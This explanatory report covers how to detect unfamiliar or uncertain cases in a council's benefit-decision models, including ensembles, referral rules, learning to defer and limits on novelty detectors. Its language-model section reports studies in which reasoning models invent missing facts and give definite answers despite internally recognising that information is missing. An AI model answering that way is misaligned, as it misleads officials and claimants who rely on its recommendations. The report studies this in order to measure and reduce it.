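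Researchers call the tenant's uncertainty aleatoric and the additional uncertainty about the boat dweller epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) introduce this distinction at length in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. More cases of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty. Reducing aleatoric uncertainty takes better information about each case, such as an additional field on the form.

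A single probability cannot distinguish variation in outcomes from uncertainty about the underlying rate, because it averages over all the possibilities the model leaves open. The chance of an award is 60% if a group's true award rate is known to be 60%, and it is also 60% if the rate is equally likely to be 20% or 100%.

Developers can get the missing information from an ensemble, by training several models on slightly different data and comparing their predictions. For example, they might train each model on 50,000 claims drawn at random from the original 50,000, with repeats allowed. The standard deviation of the award rate across these samples would be about 16 percentage points among boat dwellers, but only half a point among the 10,000 tenants. The table below shows invented predictions from five such models.

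| | Private tenant | Boat dweller |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 58% | 95% |
| Model 2 | 59% | 85% |
| Model 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Model 4 | 61% | 40% |
| Model 5 | 62% | 20% |
| Average probability | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Average of the five entropies | 0.97 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.00 bits | 0.26 bits |

The last row is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

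I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Here M is the number of models, pₘ is the prediction of model m, and p̄ is the average prediction. This quantity, the mutual information, is zero when all the models give the same probabilities. It rises when the models confidently predict different outcomes.

Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, tested disagreement among gradient-boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are popular for tabular data. They first created an artificial dataset with two fields of nine categories each. Some of the 81 combinations had 1,000 examples each and the others had none. Disagreement among ten models perfectly separated the empty combinations from the rest, even though every category was familiar on its own.

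They then mixed records from real tables with rows from an unrelated table, mostly one about songs. On a table of census records, the entropy of the average prediction had an AUROC of 52%, hardly better than guessing, while disagreement reached 89%. Entropy was better at finding wrong predictions on ordinary records, scoring 72 to disagreement's 49 on a scale where random ranking scores 0. A council would therefore want both scores. The song data, with categories filled in at random, differed from the ordinary records far more than a boat dweller's claim would differ from a council's usual claims.

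Ten models take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one. Malinin and colleagues also built a "virtual ensemble" from partly completed versions of a single model. It reached 85% on the census table with no more computation than a single model, but it did worse than separate models on most tables.

Disagreement between the models reflects a lack of data only if that lack affects them differently. Developers usually restrict a model so that it doesn't learn too much from a handful of cases. If this restriction makes all five models ignore the field that identifies boat dwellers, they will treat the boat dweller as an ordinary tenant and give nearly the same probability.

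The measure itself is also disputed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split into two entropies as standard for OOD detection. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether the split measures the right things. One of their objections is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is only 0.28 bits when every award rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, compared with 1 bit when half the models give 0% and half give 100%.

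An alternative measures uncertainty by variance. The total, p̄(1 − p̄), equals the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) plus the variance of the predictions. For the boat dweller, 0.240 = 0.163 + 0.077, so disagreement among the predictions accounts for about a third of the total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes this method and cites work by Tomov and colleagues (2025), in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty fell to near-random performance when the outcomes themselves were hard to predict. Benefit decisions are hard to predict in this way when they depend on unrecorded details.

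### One extreme claim in three models

Suppose a claimant whose rent is £400.00 leaves out the decimal point, so the record shows £40,000. The highest rent in the training cases is £2,600. Three models trained on the same claims might give the following probabilities of an award, with the other fields unchanged.

| Model | £400 | £2,600 | £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 40% | 98% | almost 100% |
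| Decision tree | 38% | 93% | 93% |
| Neural network | 41% | 95% | almost 100% |

The linear score is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted fields and converts the sum, called the logit, into a probability. Here the logit is 0.002 × (rent − 600), so each extra pound of rent raises it by 0.002. At a rent of £40,000 the logit is 78.8, and the estimated chance of a refusal is less than 1 in 10³⁴.

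Such extrapolation is sometimes reasonable. *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) gives the example of a model that has learned a linear link between body temperature and risk. No patient has a temperature of 100 °C, but a model that assigns such a patient an extremely high risk is following a sensible rule. However, the rule doesn't help if someone has mistyped the temperature.

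A decision tree sorts claims using a series of cut-offs. If its highest cut-off for rent is £1,450, it treats every higher rent alike. Malinin and colleagues observed the same behaviour in boosted trees, which apply their predictions at the edge of the data to everything beyond it. The predictions of the trees in an ensemble would therefore differ by exactly as much for a rent of £40,000 as for one of £2,600.

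Most neural networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As a result, the possible records divide into a finite number of regions, and each logit follows a straight line within a region. Past the last border between regions, the logits continue in straight lines, usually with different slopes, so the gap between them keeps growing. In the table, the gap is 3 at £2,600 and grows by 0.0005 per pound, which makes it 21.7 at £40,000.

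*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version of this result. Multiplying every field of almost any record by an ever larger number brings the network's confidence closer to 100%, provided that no two logits have identical slopes. Referring low-confidence claims cannot catch such records, even after dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence. The energy score can also fail. If either logit keeps rising with rent, the energy keeps falling, and the claim for £40,000 looks more familiar than any past claim.

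An ensemble of networks does not always reveal an unfamiliar case. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove that, under mild conditions, confidence, entropy and disagreement settle at fixed levels as a single field grows without limit. The training cases do not determine the networks' slopes at such extreme values. If all five networks in an ensemble happen to slope towards an award, disagreement falls to zero. If three slope towards an award and two towards a refusal, the average settles at 60% and disagreement is high. Greater distance from the training cases therefore does not make a warning more likely. In tests on intensive-care records by Meijerink and colleagues, ensembles became more certain on average when a randomly chosen field was far too large.

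Designers can prevent this kind of overconfidence. Hein and colleagues prove that if a network relies on similarity to training cases, and that similarity fades with distance, it gives nearly equal probabilities to all outcomes for cases far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. The council could catch a rent of £40,000 more simply, with a range check. These remedies do little for the nineteen-year-old with four dependants, whose record is close to the training cases in every field.

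### The cost of referral

Some models can pass a case on instead of deciding it. Researchers call this a reject option, but it does not mean that the claimant is refused. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the basic rule to C. K. Chow in 1957. The rule weighs the burden of a referral against the harm of a mistake.

Suppose an official's review costs £30 and a wrong automatic decision costs £150, counting later corrections and harm to the claimant. If the model gives a probability p that an award is correct, an automatic award has an expected cost of £150 × (1 − p), which is less than £30 when p is above 80%. An automatic refusal has an expected cost of £150 × p, which is less than £30 when p is below 20%. The system should refer cases between 20% and 80% to an official.

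*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in general form. If c is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of a mistake, the system refers a case when p lies between c and 1 − c. In the example, c is 0.2. If c is more than 0.5, a referral is never worth its cost. The two kinds of mistake can also have different costs. If a wrong refusal costs £600 because a family may lose its home, the system should refuse automatically only when p is below 5%.

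Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose the model treats a boat dweller as an ordinary tenant and gives a 90% chance of an award. The expected cost of an automatic award then appears to be £15, so the system makes the award. If the true rate for boat dwellers is 60%, the expected cost is really £60, twice the cost of a review. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends setting the threshold from the model's measured error rates when its probabilities are only estimates. But error rates measured on ordinary claims are poor evidence of the error rate for boat dwellers.

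Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases whose outcome is hard to determine, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. They conclude that a model that learns only to predict outcomes from records can support only ambiguity rejection, because it has no information about which records are common. The council could run a distance detector first and apply the cost rule to the claims that pass. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary claims and the cost rule 10%, officials will receive up to 15%. If the system stored the reason for each referral, officials would know whether to look for an unusual circumstance or weigh a close decision.

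Developers can also train the model to refer claims by giving it a third possible output, "refer", and penalizing each mistake by 1 and each referral by, say, 0.2. Training can then focus on the claims the model will decide itself. If the cost of a review changes, the model may need retraining, whereas developers can change a threshold in seconds.

Learning to defer also takes the official's mistakes into account. The system refers a claim if

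£150 × P(model wrong) > £30 + £150 × P(official wrong)

If officials are wrong on 10% of claims of a given type, referring one to them is worthwhile when the model's chance of error is above 30%. If they are wrong on 40%, as they might be for boat dwellers' claims, that threshold rises to 60%. A claim that both officials and the model often get wrong can therefore stay with the model because the model is cheaper.

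*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested systems that sorted photographs into 100 categories and could defer to a simulated expert. The expert was right 94% of the time on the categories it knew and guessed on the others. When it knew between 30 and 90 categories, a system trained to defer was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that deferred when the model's confidence was low. In another experiment, a system trained with an earlier method learned never to defer. The model's errors on its training cases fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring appeared to offer no benefit.

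The council would struggle to train such a system from its files. The recorded outcome of each past claim is the official's own decision, so the files can't show when an official was wrong. The council would need second opinions or appeal results to estimate how often officials make mistakes.

Recent work drops the assumption that the expert's accuracy is constant. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use the expert's recent results to predict current reliability. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy that rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for referring a case depends on how many cases are already waiting. These deferral rules still learn from past cases and can be as wrong about an unfamiliar claim as the decision model is. *Density-Ratio Losses for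 Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that a system may fail to defer when its model is unreliable, and recommends checking for this before use.

### Language models and missing facts

The council might instead give a language model the whole case file, including letters and officials' notes, and ask it to recommend a decision. Companies train these models on vast amounts of text and seldom publish it, so the council could not tell whether a boat dweller's claim is out of distribution. The training text might include thousands of discussions of mooring fees or none. The council could more practically ask whether the model detects that a file lacks a necessary fact or contains an unusual one.

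The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* defines novelty by the system's intended scope instead of its training data. One of its examples is an insurance system that passes unusual or complex claims to specialists. It notes that the scope's boundaries can be hard to define, and that finding them requires many labelled examples from both inside and outside the scope.

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models abstain, which means withholding a definite answer, expressing uncertainty or asking for more information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some rest on false premises or concern things nobody knows. Those most relevant to the council have "underspecified context", which means they lack a necessary fact. The researchers made some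 of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A similar test for the council would delete the rent from a claim and ask how much benefit is due.

The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones in the same family. Another language model judged whether each answer counted as an abstention. It was right on 88% of a sample that people checked, so small differences between models mean little.

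Training the two reasoning models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining than their original versions, by 24% on average. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often invented the missing information. Doubt appeared more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a council that saw only the recommendation could miss a warning. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both types of model and caused few unnecessary abstentions.

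The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work still finds the problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, although they did well on solvable ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, models detected missing information and abstained more often, but they still sometimes gave a definite answer after recognising that a fact was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, even when they do not abstain.

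This suggests that part of the problem is how models use what they detect, which training can change. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a reward for efficient reasoning also improved abstention. This fits the earlier finding that more reasoning did not help, because long reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify answering despite missing information.

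The council could also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which these percentages were a poor guide to uncertainty on new kinds of question, although other studies improved them with further training. The council could also put the same file to the model several times and refer it if the recommendation changes. But the answers all come from one model, so they may share the same false assumption about the missing rent.

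Tests with deleted facts resemble a real problem in benefit claims. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without a lawyer may leave out relevant facts because they do not know which ones matter. The Home Office's pilot of asylum interview summaries produced only an overall rate of faulty summaries, which does not show whether summaries of unusual cases were faulty more often.

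The council could run its own test on 400 closed files. Officials would delete a decisive fact from each of 200 files and leave the others complete. If the model's output included a request for the missing fact for 80 of the altered files, and a request for unnecessary information for 6 of the complete ones, its detection rate would be 40% and its false alarm rate 3%. Officials could also add an unusual fact to some files, such as a second rent mentioned in a letter, and check whether the recommendation reflected it.

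Files about rare circumstances are harder to collect, but invented concepts may serve as a substitute. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on concepts that do not exist and finds that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. The council could therefore insert an invented type of tenancy into a file and see whether the model questions it or confidently applies a rule.

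## Why do detectors miss subtle novelty?

A claim can contain something new in a field that the detector reads and still get an ordinary novelty score. The simplest reason is that most detectors combine all the fields into one number, so normal variation in the other fields can hide the unusual one.

### One unusual field among a hundred

Suppose each record has 100 independent fields, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and ordinary values follow bell curves. A new group of claimants differs from past ones in a single field, where their values average 3 instead of 0 but have the same spread.

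A detector that reads only this field can flag every value more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average in either direction, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. It misses a claim from the new group if the claim's value is below 1.96, which is 1.04 standard deviations below the group's average. About 15% of a bell curve lies that far below its average, so the detection rate is about 85%.

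The squared distance adds up all the fields:

d² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₀²

For ordinary claims, each square has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so d² has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. It follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, so 5% of ordinary claims exceed a threshold of 124.3. In the new group, the unusual field adds 3² = 9 to the average, raising it to 109, and the standard deviation rises to √(200 + 4 × 9), or 15.4. The threshold is about one standard deviation above the group's average, so about 16% of its claims exceed it. The detection rate falls from 85% to 16% because the unusual field adds only 9 to a total with an ordinary standard deviation of 14.

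With ten fields instead of 100, the squared distance would catch about 49% of the group. Giving a detector more fields can therefore make it worse at finding some novel claims. This matters to councils because their new DWP feed about Universal Credit claimants includes 73 additional items.

Related fields make subtle novelty easier to detect if the detector accounts for their correlation. Suppose the unusual field normally has a correlation of 0.8 with one other field, and that other field has an ordinary value. The unusual field then adds 9 / (1 − 0.8²) = 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance instead of 9, and the detection rate over 100 fields rises to about 50%.

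Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to choose a category. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on photographs in 1,000 categories and used the Mahalanobis distance between features to detect three kinds of unfamiliar image: objects from other categories, textures, and wildlife.

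They then repeated the test with only the most useful features. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the familiar and unfamiliar images together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

No one can choose a working detector's features this way, because doing so requires examples of the novelty the detector is supposed to find. The choice also failed to transfer, since the 32 directions chosen for objects from other categories improved detection of those objects but made detection of textures and wildlife much worse. Similarly, a council that chose its fields to reveal boat dwellers might make the nineteen-year-old with four dependants harder to find. Two methods that try to discount irrelevant features using only familiar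 images gave little or no improvement on the two more modern networks.

### Information that training discards

Choosing the right features helps only if the network has learned them. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. The training images contained no dogs, so training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

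Confidence can fail for the same reason. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

To estimate how much useful information the features still contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses those features but, unlike an ordinary detector, learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On the harder image sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an error that no detector using those features can remove. That goes slightly too far, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

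*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap between oracles and detectors in a different set of tests. It also found a faulty test, in which the supposedly novel images included a category from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. A council could make the same mistake by holding back claims marked "boat" as novel test cases while leaving other boat dwellers' claims in the training data under "other".

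Li and colleagues' broader objection is that these detectors do not measure what their users want to know, which is whether an image comes from a different distribution. A distance between features shows whether the network represents an image unusually, and low confidence shows that the network does not clearly favor one known category. For example, many familiar photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and confidence is low. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 60%.

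Detectors also miss subtle novelty in text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences from image captions as unfamiliar data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar examples, the confidence-based detectors missed at least 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which is no better than guessing.

Measuring disagreement between models doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Li and colleagues detected new categories by estimating how much plausible versions of a model differed. Detection got worse as they added training images from familiar categories, because the extra data made the versions more alike. Similarly, if the council trained its five models on 500,000 ordinary claims instead of 50,000, the models might agree more closely about a claim unlike any in the training data.

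### Gaps inside the normal range

A case can be novel because it falls in a gap between familiar cases, although people often picture novel cases at the edge of the data, with a very high rent or a very low age. In *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, Lazebnik (2024) gives the example of a researcher who measures men in Bolivia, where the average height is 163.0 cm, and in the Netherlands, where it is 183.8 cm. A model trained on these two groups would do badly for men from most other countries, whose heights lie in between.

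Lazebnik uses the term inside, or interpolatory, novelty for a value that a detector classifies as out of distribution even though the training cases include both a lower and a higher value. A range check accepts every such value because it uses only the lowest and highest training values.

Suppose that in past claims, council tenants paid between £380 and £520 a month and private tenants paid between £850 and £2,600. A housing association then opens flats at an intermediate rent of £680. A range check passes these rents because they fall between £380 and £2,600, and a check based on Mahalanobis distance may pass them too because they are close to the average. Dividing rents into bands would reveal the gap only if at least one band fell entirely between £520 and £850.

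Nearest-neighbour distance, which Lazebnik uses for his own tests, can detect the gap in principle, but ordinary variation in other fields can still hide it. If the standard deviation of rent is £400, the nearest past rent, £520, is £160 away, or 0.4 standard deviations. With ten independent bell-shaped fields, the nearest of 50,000 past claims is typically about 1.2 standard deviations from an ordinary new one. Adding the 0.4 difference in rent would increase that distance only to √(1.2² + 0.4²), or about 1.26.

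Lazebnik argues that established detectors, including isolation forests and one-class SVMs, cannot capture this kind of novelty because they treat anomalies symmetrically around the centre of the data. The claim is true of the Mahalanobis distance with a single average, but too strong for a one-class SVM, which can draw separate boundaries around separate groups if its settings allow.

In one set of tests on artificial tables, models generally made larger errors on values outside the past range than on values in a gap within it. The fields in those tables were independent, however, so the results may not apply to records in which rent, income and household size are related. A gap is less harmful if officials apply the same rules inside it as on either side. A model can often estimate the outcome for a rent of £680 from those for £520 and £850, but not if different rules apply to the rents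 in between.

When a case has several fields, "inside the past data" can mean more than one thing. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction within the convex hull of the training cases, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The nineteen-year-old with four dependants is inside the past ranges for age and household size but probably outside the hull, because past claimants with large households were older.

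A council still cannot flag every case outside the hull. If all past cases lay on a circle, every new point on that circle would fall outside the polygon connecting them. Ordinary new records also fall outside the hull more often as the number of fields grows, so a hull check would produce more false alarms.

### Why no detector is best at everything

The council could catch the intermediate rents with a detector designed for that gap, but it would have to know about the gap first. A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 explains why this knowledge matters. Let p(x) be the probability or density of a record x among ordinary claims, and q(x) its probability or density among claims of one particular novel kind. For any false alarm rate, the detector with the highest detection rate flags the records with the highest values of

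q(x) / p(x)

Flagging a type of record adds p to the false alarm rate and q to the detection rate. The council gets the most detections by first flagging the types with the highest ratio of q to p and stopping when it reaches the highest false alarm rate it can accept. It can estimate p from past claims, but it cannot estimate q without knowing something about the novel claims.

In the first example, where one field shifts upwards by 3, the ratio is exp(3z − 4.5). It rises with z, so the best detector flags only high values of that field. At a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 and the detection rate is 91%, compared with 85% for a detector that also flags low values.

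The table below compares four detectors on two kinds of novelty. In the first, one of 100 fields shifts upwards by 3 standard deviations. In the second, all 100 fields shift upwards by 0.3 standard deviations. The two shifts have the same squared size, since 3² and 100 × 0.3² both equal 9. Every detector flags deviations in both directions and has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| What the detector measures | One field shifts by 3 | All 100 fields shift by 0.3 |
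|---|---|---|
| The one field that shifts by 3 in the first case | 85% | 6% |
| The largest deviation in any field | 35% | 8% |
| The squared distance over all fields | 16% | 16% |
| The average of all fields | 6% | 85% |

The detectors that do best on one kind of novelty do little better than guessing on the other. The squared distance avoids the worst results, but it does badly on both. These failures are examples of the blind spots that Zhang and colleagues proved no detector can avoid.

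The ratio also explains why a more accurate model of ordinary claims can be a worse detector. In a one-field example from Li and colleagues, ordinary values centre on 0 and novel values on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate density model gives very low values the same novelty scores as very high ones, and its AUROC is about 86%. If the model wrongly places ordinary claims far below 0, the novelty score rises with the value, and the AUROC is about 92%.

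The conflict between modelling familiar data accurately and detecting novelty also appears with real images. In one experiment, researchers deliberately made a density model of familiar features less accurate by replacing its estimates of how the features vary together with a much cruder pattern. As the model became less accurate, it steadily improved at detecting new categories. A council therefore cannot judge a detector by how well it describes ordinary claims.

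### When can a detector learn from ordinary cases?

Perhaps the council could avoid specifying q exactly and assume only that novel claims have some general property, such as being far from past ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigate which assumptions are enough. They consider a learning method A that turns n ordinary training cases S into a detector A(S). OOD detection is learnable if

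E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) falls to 0 as n grows

Here R is the average loss from the detector's mistakes, and inf R(h) is the lowest average loss that any detector h under consideration could achieve. The method must satisfy this for every pair of ordinary and novel distributions that the developers consider possible. Fang and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no method can do so if the developers rule nothing out.

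Detectors can miss some novel claims because ordinary claims can produce the same records. Suppose 2% of ordinary claims and 30% of novel ones share a certain record. If 100 of the month's 10,000 claims are novel, 198 ordinary claims and 30 novel ones will have this record, so passing them all causes fewer mistakes than flagging them all. If 2,000 are novel, 160 ordinary claims and 600 novel ones will have it, so flagging them all is better. The past claims are identical in both cases, so a detector can't learn the right choice from them, however much it trains.

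Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, learning is impossible for many common types of detector if the number of possible records is infinite. For the neural networks they study, detection without overlap is learnable only if that number is finite. A detector could then, in principle, memorise every ordinary record and flag all others. The number of possible administrative records is finite, but this is little help in practice because the number can be far larger than the set of past cases. The earlier example of ten fields with five values each had about 9.8 million possible records, and the council has 50,000 past claims.

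Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach less pessimistic conclusions by adding assumptions. They also ask whether developers can know in advance how many training cases they will need. The table summarises their results for numerical records.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? | Is there a fixed number of cases that is enough? |
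|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and novel records never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a minimum distance apart | Yes | Yes, if ordinary records lie within a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if ordinary records lie within a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and ordinary records fill a region without gaps or dents | No, with two or more fields | No |
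| The same, and ordinary records have a probability density | Yes | No |

The second row describes far novelty. Fang and colleagues also show in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that a nearest-neighbour detector can learn to recognise it under suitable conditions. They extend their main results to the AUROC, so choosing a threshold is not the only source of difficulty. They describe whether near novelty, which may involve overlap, can be detected as an open question.

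Benefit records do not fit the more hopeful rows of the table well. Rents cluster at round numbers and official limits, so their density does not change gradually, and many fields have only a few possible values. A new group of claimants is also unlikely to be separated from every past claimant by a minimum distance. But these results only concern guarantees, and a detector without one can still work well on the novelty a council meets. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties.

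### Examples, richer features and named targets

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on examples of novel cases. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* concludes that detectors trained on labelled ordinary and novel cases tend to outperform others, but need complete and accurate labels.

In a common version, outlier exposure, developers train the decision model itself to predict the correct outcome for ordinary cases and to assign equal probability to every outcome for a collection of outliers. The council could collect unusual past claims and train its model to give each a 50% chance of an award, so that the system refers similar claims to an official.

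Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved an image classifier's detection of new categories on most of their test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers. It also made the classifier worse at its main task, as accuracy on altered photographs of familiar objects, such as blurred or noisy ones, fell by more than 10%. The equivalent for the council would be a model that becomes unsure about claims from the neighbouring district, which it could previously have decided correctly.

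Developers can instead add an extra category for novel cases, so that novelty doesn't have to appear as doubt between known outcomes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. A council that used boat dwellers as its examples of novelty might therefore catch people who live in caravans but miss the nineteen-year-old.

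If real examples of novel cases are scarce, developers can make artificial ones. Regmi (2026) does this for images in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, but notes that novelty that closely resembles familiar categories is inherently difficult to detect and that most research has focused on easier cases. Artificial outliers also reflect their designers' assumptions about what novelty looks like, and provide no evidence that those assumptions are correct.

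Richer features address a different cause of failure. A network pretrained on a vast collection of images may already distinguish cats from dogs, even if its current task does not require it. Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining usually helps. When detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, the one using a standard network's confidence missed 77% of objects from other categories, compared with 56% for one using a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. Even for the large network, however, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect. Some of the gains in their other comparisons came from networks whose pretraining had included images from the same collection as the supposedly novel ones.

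The remaining option is to build detectors for particular kinds of novelty. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that researchers should state which kind they mean, because progress on one can create false confidence about others. Li and colleagues accept that detection can work when examples of a known kind are available, but object that in many settings each novel case differs from the last.

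The objection is weaker for a benefit office than for a self-driving car, because experienced officials could list many circumstances that have caused trouble before, and developers could write a check for each. A rule that flags claimants under 21 with three or more dependants would catch the nineteen-year-old, however many other fields the record contains. But twenty independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, would together flag about 18% of ordinary claims, and they would still miss any circumstance that nobody had thought of.

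### From photographs to benefit claims

Dilution, the Neyman-Pearson result and the theorems about learning do not depend on images, so they apply equally to tables. Li and colleagues' experiments apply less completely, because they concern features that a network has learned for another task, whereas the council's detector can read the original fields. If it compares whole records, it can register that a claimant lives on a boat even if the decision model has learned to ignore the type of home. Li and colleagues' criticism therefore applies most strongly to the easiest option, reusing the decision model's own confidence.

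The fields of a claim also have names and meanings, unlike the features inside a network, so officials can say which ones matter for a decision. Developers can then leave out the other fields or test the important ones separately. This reduces dilution without requiring examples of novel claims, but it still relies on the officials' view of what novelty might look like.

A council's model can still work on many cases that are new to the council. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should recognise a change or cope with it. Coping is usually better for a blurred photograph or a claim from a similar district, and a detector that flags every such case wastes officials' time.

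Overlap between new and ordinary cases is probably worse in tables than in photographs, because people in very different situations can have identical records. Suppose 40% of claims from a new group have records distributed exactly like those of ordinary claims, and the other 60% have records that no ordinary claimant could have. At a false alarm rate of 5%, even a perfect detector would flag all of the 60% but only 5% of the rest, so it would detect 62% of the group's claims. Detecting many more without raising the false alarm rate would require information that the records do not contain.

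## How well do detectors work on records about people?

Only tests on real records can show how far new and ordinary cases overlap. Most tests that score people's records one at a time use records from intensive care, because hospitals measure these patients continually and researchers can obtain large databases of the measurements.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà ran an early set of these tests in *Trust Issues* (2020). Their models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The data covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, from the MIMIC-III database, and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States, from the eICU database. They turned 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, into 588 fields that summarise different parts of each stay. They tested the confidence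 of single networks, disagreement within ensembles, and two simple detectors that used only the records.

In one study, researchers removed one group of patients at a time from the training data, such as newborns, black patients or people with epilepsy, and treated that group as novel. In the Boston data, the detectors detected newborns, whose records differed most from the rest, and failed on every other group. For emergency admissions, they did hardly better than guessing. The models also predicted deaths less well for emergency patients, with an AUROC of 71% to 74%, compared with about 85% for patients in general. A hospital whose training data lacked emergency patients would have received poor predictions for them without reliable warning.

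The opposite happened when the researchers treated one whole database as novel. The records in the two databases hardly overlapped, and the two simple detectors separated them best. Yet models trained on one database predicted deaths well in the other. A detector can therefore miss a group for which the model predicts poorly and flag one for which it predicts well.

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, got better results at a hospital in Amsterdam. They trained detectors on patients' last day in intensive care and tested them on patients who were not ready to leave. A normalizing flow recognised patients four to five days from discharge almost perfectly. It also recognised patients with COVID-19, which was missing from its training data, with an AUROC above 90%, and three other detectors exceeded 70%. No field recorded whether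 a patient was on a ventilator, but most detectors still gave ventilated patients higher novelty scores. These patients were probably much sicker than patients about to be discharged, which would have changed many measurements.

### Far novelty is nearly solved, near novelty is not

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023; published in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2025) compares far and near novelty. It tests seven detectors that model the records and 17 that use a trained prediction model, on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database.

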